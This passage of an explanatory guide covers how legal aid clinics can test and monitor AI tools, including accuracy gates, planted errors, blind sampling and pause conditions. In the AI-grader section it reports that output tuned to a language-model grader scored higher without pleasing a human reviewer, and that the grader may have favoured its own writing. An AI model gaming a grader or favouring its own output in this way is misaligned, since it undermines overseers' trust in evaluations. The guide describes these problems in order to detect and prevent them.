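| Performance and accuracy | Does the tool get the right answer? | Known error rates for each type of defect, on notices whose answers lawyers have agreed |
| Usability and equity | Can the people who will use it finish the task? | New volunteers, including Spanish speakers, complete it without the builders' help |
| Human oversight and safety | Does a person control every decision that could harm someone, and does the tool fail safely? | A measured catch rate for the volunteer and lawyer together, and tests in which the tool hands over doubtful cases |
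| Adoption and change management | Can the organisation staff it and fit it into the work? | A named owner, a training plan and enough review time on an ordinary clinic day |
| Sustainability and maintenance | Will it stay accurate after the builders leave? | Legal staff have changed a rule and rerun the tests themselves, and the budget covers running costs |

Hagan and Al Haider suggest that an organisation needs to pass the first three gates before it tries a tool on real cases, and the last two before it makes the tool a regular part of its work. They also recommend passing the gates in order. One team tested several at once, found an error in its legal rules during usability testing, and lost about two weeks repeating accuracy tests it thought it had finished.

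Some of the work for the last two gates has to start earlier, though. A pilot with real clients already needs somebody who can stop it. One team assumed for two quarters that its main contact could approve a pilot, then learned that the decision belonged to someone who had taken no part in the project. Builders should find out at the first meeting who makes that decision and ask that person what evidence they would want. They can also ask which failure would make the organisation refuse to go ahead, which Hagan and Al Haider recommend doing in the first week.

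The gates have no set pass marks, so an office should write its own before it sees any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to accept whatever the tool scored. The telephone intake team concluded that the score should also determine what the organisation may use the tool for and how much supervision is needed. For example, a clinic might allow the tool only on three-day notices for unpaid rent, with a lawyer checking every file, and have staff handle all other notices manually.

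### Writing the test

No standard existed for the students to test against, though they had hoped their legal partners would have one. The experts could recognise good work but had not written down what made it good, so the teams spent hours going through examples with them to turn that judgement into criteria. The intake team wrote its criteria before showing them to the hotline's paralegals. It later decided it should have consulted the paralegals first, because they would supervise the tool.

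Two lawyers should label each test notice separately, because the eviction-notice team's experienced reviewers often disagreed. The percentage of items on which two people agree can overstate their consistency. If each flags 10% of items at random, they will still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave the item unflagged. In that case, 91% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Where the lawyers differ, they should settle the answer together and rewrite the criterion that caused the disagreement. The eviction-notice team measured agreement only after it had built a prototype, and advises others to measure it before they build anything.

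A test also needs many more rare and dangerous cases than the office normally sees, because a good average score can hide failures on them. FETCH, the Oregon referral tool, rarely uncovered domestic violence. If abuse appeared in 2 of 100 test cases, a tool that missed both could still score 98%. An office should write at least 20 cases for each serious danger and report the results separately. It can write them by changing a single fact in an ordinary case.

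The test should match how people will use the tool. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests language models on questions about SNAP food assistance, using criteria that policy experts have checked. The first 12 models met an average of 28% of the criteria when limited to one reply and no web search. They met 53% when they could ask follow-up questions and 58% when they could also search. A clinic that tested an interview tool with single questions would underestimate how well it performs. Vals AI also reserves 230 of its 459 scenarios for published results. An office should hold back some of its own cases too, so that the developers cannot adjust the tool to fit them.

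### Why invented users misled the students

The teams mostly could not use client files for privacy reasons, so they began with invented clients. Hagan and Al Haider say many of these were too generic to stand in for real ones. It is easy to invent a tenant who has one problem, knows her dates and answers questions in order, but a tool that does well with a hundred such tenants may still fail with real ones.

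The intake team tested its system with simulated callers, then with volunteers playing those callers, then with the hotline's paralegals, and finally with people trying to break it. Each round exposed failures the earlier ones had missed. Besides the premature rejection, the paralegals found that the Spanish version of the conversation had broken down and that the system was sending some cases to the wrong place. The team wished it had brought in a real tester by the third week, when such faults are easier to fix.

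Testing with specialists can also mislead. Lawyers who handled expungements every day moved easily through the screener, but lawyers from other fields got stuck immediately because using it required knowing how to read a criminal-history report. A volunteer at an eviction clinic is more like the lawyers from other fields.

Even realistic role-play doesn't reproduce a tenant's fear. Educated testers playing tenants in a calm classroom understood the tool well but still seemed ready to trust its output without checking, and a frightened tenant is unlikely to be more careful. A usability test can therefore show that people can use the tool, but the office needs other evidence that they will notice its mistakes. The office could learn more at little risk by running the tool on real cases that staff have already finished, if its confidentiality rules allow.

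### AI graders and human raters

Lawyers take a long time to read hundreds of answers, so developers often use a second language model to grade them. Steenhuis and Harvey used GPT-5-nano to grade the follow-up questions that FETCH produced for 416 requests for legal help, checking them for relevance and readability. With the original instructions, 83.2% of the question sets passed. With a version that put plain language first, 83.9% passed. With a third version that added explicit rules, such as always explaining a legal term in brackets, 89.9% passed.

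An experienced attorney then compared the two new versions on 146 items. She preferred the plain-language version 79 times and the one with explicit rules 64 times, and could not decide on the other three. That difference could easily be chance, so she may have had no real preference. But she did not notice the grader's six-point improvement.

Steenhuis and Harvey suggest that the extra rules helped the questions meet the grader's criteria but made them sound less natural. GPT-5-nano had also helped write the questions, and it may have favoured its own style. The study had only one human rater, so it is unclear whether other attorneys would have agreed with her.

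A stronger grader still makes mistakes. Vals AI compared four models with SNAP experts on 124 grading decisions and chose the best, Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with the experts on 80.6%. Claude failed 15 items that the experts had passed and passed 7 that they had failed. Together, these errors lowered the score by about six points, but the 7 wrong passes would worry a clinic more because they hide bad answers.

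Steenhuis and Harvey recommend AI grading for quick diagnosis and for detecting when a change has made something worse. That seems right, but a lawyer should still read every answer to a dangerous case and a random sample of the answers that the grader passed.

### Testing the tool and its reviewers together

The final test has to include a lawyer, because the office files what the lawyer approves. The office could give volunteers a set of practice notices to work through, some with the tool's help and some without, and then send all of them to a lawyer for approval under the usual time limit. It should put deliberate errors in some of the tool's findings, because a good tool will not make enough errors on its own to test whether people catch them. The office then counts the errors that remain after approval, the correct findings that people rejected, and the minutes they spent.

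The UK government's AI incubator, i.AI, suggests a similar arrangement, in which an "operator" uses the tool and a "supervisor" checks the output. Its article *i.AI's approach to evaluation* also describes how it matches the method to the tool's stage:

| Stage | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Scoping and incubation | Set out how the tool should bring about its benefits, and test the accuracy of its output |
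| Alpha | Interview and survey users, and collect early figures on time saved, use and satisfaction |
| Beta | Run a randomised trial or a close substitute, and gather evidence on value for money |

This sequence delays the expensive trial until the tool has stopped changing every week. If developers cannot pause their work, i.AI suggests evaluating a fixed version of the tool. To keep people in the comparison group from using the tool, it suggests randomising whole teams, or giving everyone access in turn so that those still waiting serve as the comparison.

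i.AI tracks six measures across its tools: time saved, quality of output, user satisfaction, running costs, number of users and potential reach. None of them is the supervisor's catch rate, although i.AI is willing to add others. For legal aid, that rate should come before the alpha stage if real clients are involved, because interviews and surveys reveal only the mistakes that users noticed.

i.AI also proposes non-inferiority testing, a method from medicine. Instead of proving that the new process is better, the office shows that it is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This suits a tool whose main benefit is speed, but it takes a lot of files. If about 6% of answers are wrong under either process, an office would need roughly 1,700 files in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points. For a margin of five points it would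 need about 280, but few clinics could accept that much extra error.

### A monitoring routine

Small offices will rarely be able to run a large trial before release, so much of their evidence has to come from ordinary use. The intake team advises planning for this in the first week of a project, because it is much easier to set up the necessary record-keeping at the start than to add it later.

The simplest record is a log of overrides, cases where a reviewer changes or rejects the tool's output. The ICO's *Human review*, a list of controls for organisations that use AI, recommends recording the reason for each override and reporting test results to senior managers. A short list of reasons, such as "wrong law", "misread document" and "missing fact", makes the log easy to fill in and the reasons easy to count. If "wrong law" appears five times in a week, a guide is probably out of date.

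When overrides fall or approvals rise, the tool may have improved or volunteers may have stopped checking its output. Overrides may also fall because volunteers have stopped using the tool, as many caseworkers in the Los Angeles pilot did, so the office should also record how often volunteers use it.

To tell these apart, a second person should review a random sample of approved files, including some in which the tool found nothing. She should work from the original documents, without seeing the first decision or the tool's output, and finish within a day or two, while the clinic may still be able to correct the tenant's answer. Staff will also want to recheck files that look urgent or odd, but they should leave those out of the error rate because they did not choose them at random.

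Planting errors measures the catch rate much faster than waiting for natural ones. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, an office would need about 600 outputs to see 30 natural errors, but it can plant 30 in practice files over a few months. If reviewers catch 21 of the 30, their true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 85%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the office should not assume a 95% catch rate. The ICO lists a version of this method, which it calls "mystery shopping", among its options. Staff should know that errors will be planted, but not when.

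The office should rerun its full test whenever the law or the model changes. A vendor can replace a model without customers noticing, so the contract should require the vendor to tell the office. Between full tests, the office can use a short set of questions, like Alaska's 16, as a quick check. It should compare results answer by answer, because a new model that fixes ten answers and spoils ten others will have the same total score.

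When the law changes, someone must update the answer key before testing the tool again. A test written before California extended its eviction deadline to ten days would mark the correct answer as an error. Routine updates also need to be scheduled. The intake team's tool takes its income limits from a folder where staff put the new poverty guidelines each year. The partner preferred this to having software fetch the figures from the web, but it works only if someone remembers to add them.

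### How many approvals to check

Suppose the second reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen approvals and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 3%. If the rate is *p*, the chance that any one approval is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* in the sample are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

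(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 100, this gives 2.95%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers a particular harm, and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless. Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean files needed to rule out a given rate:

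*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 1%, *n* is 298.1, so the office has to check 299 files.

| Error rate to rule out | Approvals to check, with no errors found | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 3% | 99 | 33 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 199 hours |

If the reviewer finds one error, she needs to check 473 files instead of 299 to rule out an error rate of 1% or more. A good process may also fail the 299-file test, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% would produce 299 files without an error only about 22% of the time.

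The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer notices every error. If she notices only 60% of them, a clean sample of 100 files is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 5%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 498 clean files. Planting errors in the files she reviews would show what share she catches, and so how much to adjust the calculation.

A clinic that checked five files a week would need 60 weeks to check the 299 needed to rule out a 1% error rate. By then the model or the law will probably have changed, and the early files will reflect an outdated process. Ruling out a 1% rate is therefore unrealistic for most offices, but they can rule out a 5% rate within about three months and use targeted tests for errors that could cause someone to lose their home.

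### Who can pause the tool

Someone has to be responsible for the results. Hagan and Al Haider distinguish the frontline lawyer, who knows how the work can go wrong, from the institutional owner, who can commit the organisation to hosting, legal review and upkeep. Several teams had assumed their partner would host the finished tool, but found they had to arrange hosting separately. In a small charity one person may fill both roles, but staff should know who that person is, and that person should have the power to switch the tool off.

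She will be reluctant to use it. If going back to manual work means seeing 15 tenants on a clinic day instead of 42, a pause does visible harm, while the errors it prevents are invisible. It is easier to agree the conditions beforehand. An eviction clinic might pause the tool if:

- one serious error reaches a client, such as a wrong deadline or a missing defence;
- two or more errors of any kind turn up in a month's sample of 20 approvals;
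- reviewers catch fewer planted errors than the minimum the clinic has set;
- the law or the model has changed and the tool has not yet passed the test again.

The second condition would stop a process with a 2% error rate in about one month in 17, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. It would stop one with a 15% error rate in its first month about 82% of the time. It would stop one with a 5% error rate in only about one month in four, so the clinic should also keep a running total.

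A team can pause an AI tool only if it has another way to do the work. The ICO recommends having a manual or partly manual process ready and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the fault. A clinic needs the paper checklist and volunteers who have used it recently. Pausing one function may also be enough, for example turning off defect-spotting but keeping the deadline calculator.

### What small offices can afford and share

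*Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) draws on the chatbots in Alaska and British Columbia to suggest how much staff time a chatbot needs. It suggests at least 30% of one staff member's time for building the source material and reviewing output, and at least 30% of another person's time for technical work. In a charity with four full-time advisers, the total is equivalent to 15% of the advice staff's time. Both chatbots serve the public. A tool that only staff use may need less time, but it will still need some every month.

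Running costs are easy to overlook because builders often work on free trials. The student team that drafted letters for disabled tenants admitted that it had never worked out what its tool would cost the partner to run. Testing also costs money. At Vals AI's listed prices, one run of its 230 test scenarios costs about $900 with Claude Opus 5, which led the ranking in October 2026 with 77%, and about $18 with MiMo V2.6 Pro, which scored 69%.

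Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas started with AI tools for its own staff. Ayala (2026), in *From Pilot to Practice*, reports that two internal chatbots, one for legal research and one for office policies, came into daily use in spring 2026, while a public one was still in preparation that September. Staff can send feedback from within the tools. This is inexpensive and useful, but it can't replace blind sampling because staff can report only the mistakes they notice. The organisation also decided to run AI on its own computers, to protect client data and rely less on services that charge by use. A much smaller office could not easily do the same.

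A small office can reasonably keep an override log, give each volunteer a few practice notices with planted errors, and have a lawyer review five approved files a week, which takes 1 hour 40 minutes at 20 minutes per file. Writing the test takes the most work, but offices in the same state could share it because they apply the same law. If ten offices each contributed 30 notices with agreed answers, they would have 300, more than any of them is likely to write alone.

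Stanford's Legal Help Commons is an attempt to organise such sharing. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Legal Help Commons*, it covers benchmarks, scoring criteria, cost models and working groups on particular tasks. Hagan and Al Haider plan a package for each of the five student projects, containing a shared set of tests and the standard a tool must meet before a pilot. The packages are drafts, with each component labelled ready, drafted or not yet started, so an office should have its own lawyer check the answers before relying on them.

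The models that Vals AI tested struggled when the answer depended on the procedures of a particular state, county or office. A national test can hardly cover these procedures, so each clinic has to add test cases about its own courthouse and intake rules.

Offices can share test results for the same version of a tool, but not their reviewers' catch rates, which depend on local training and workload. Pooling blind samples is risky for the same reason. If nine offices made no errors and a tenth made errors in 8% of its approvals, the average would be 0.8%, which would hide the tenth office's much higher error rate.
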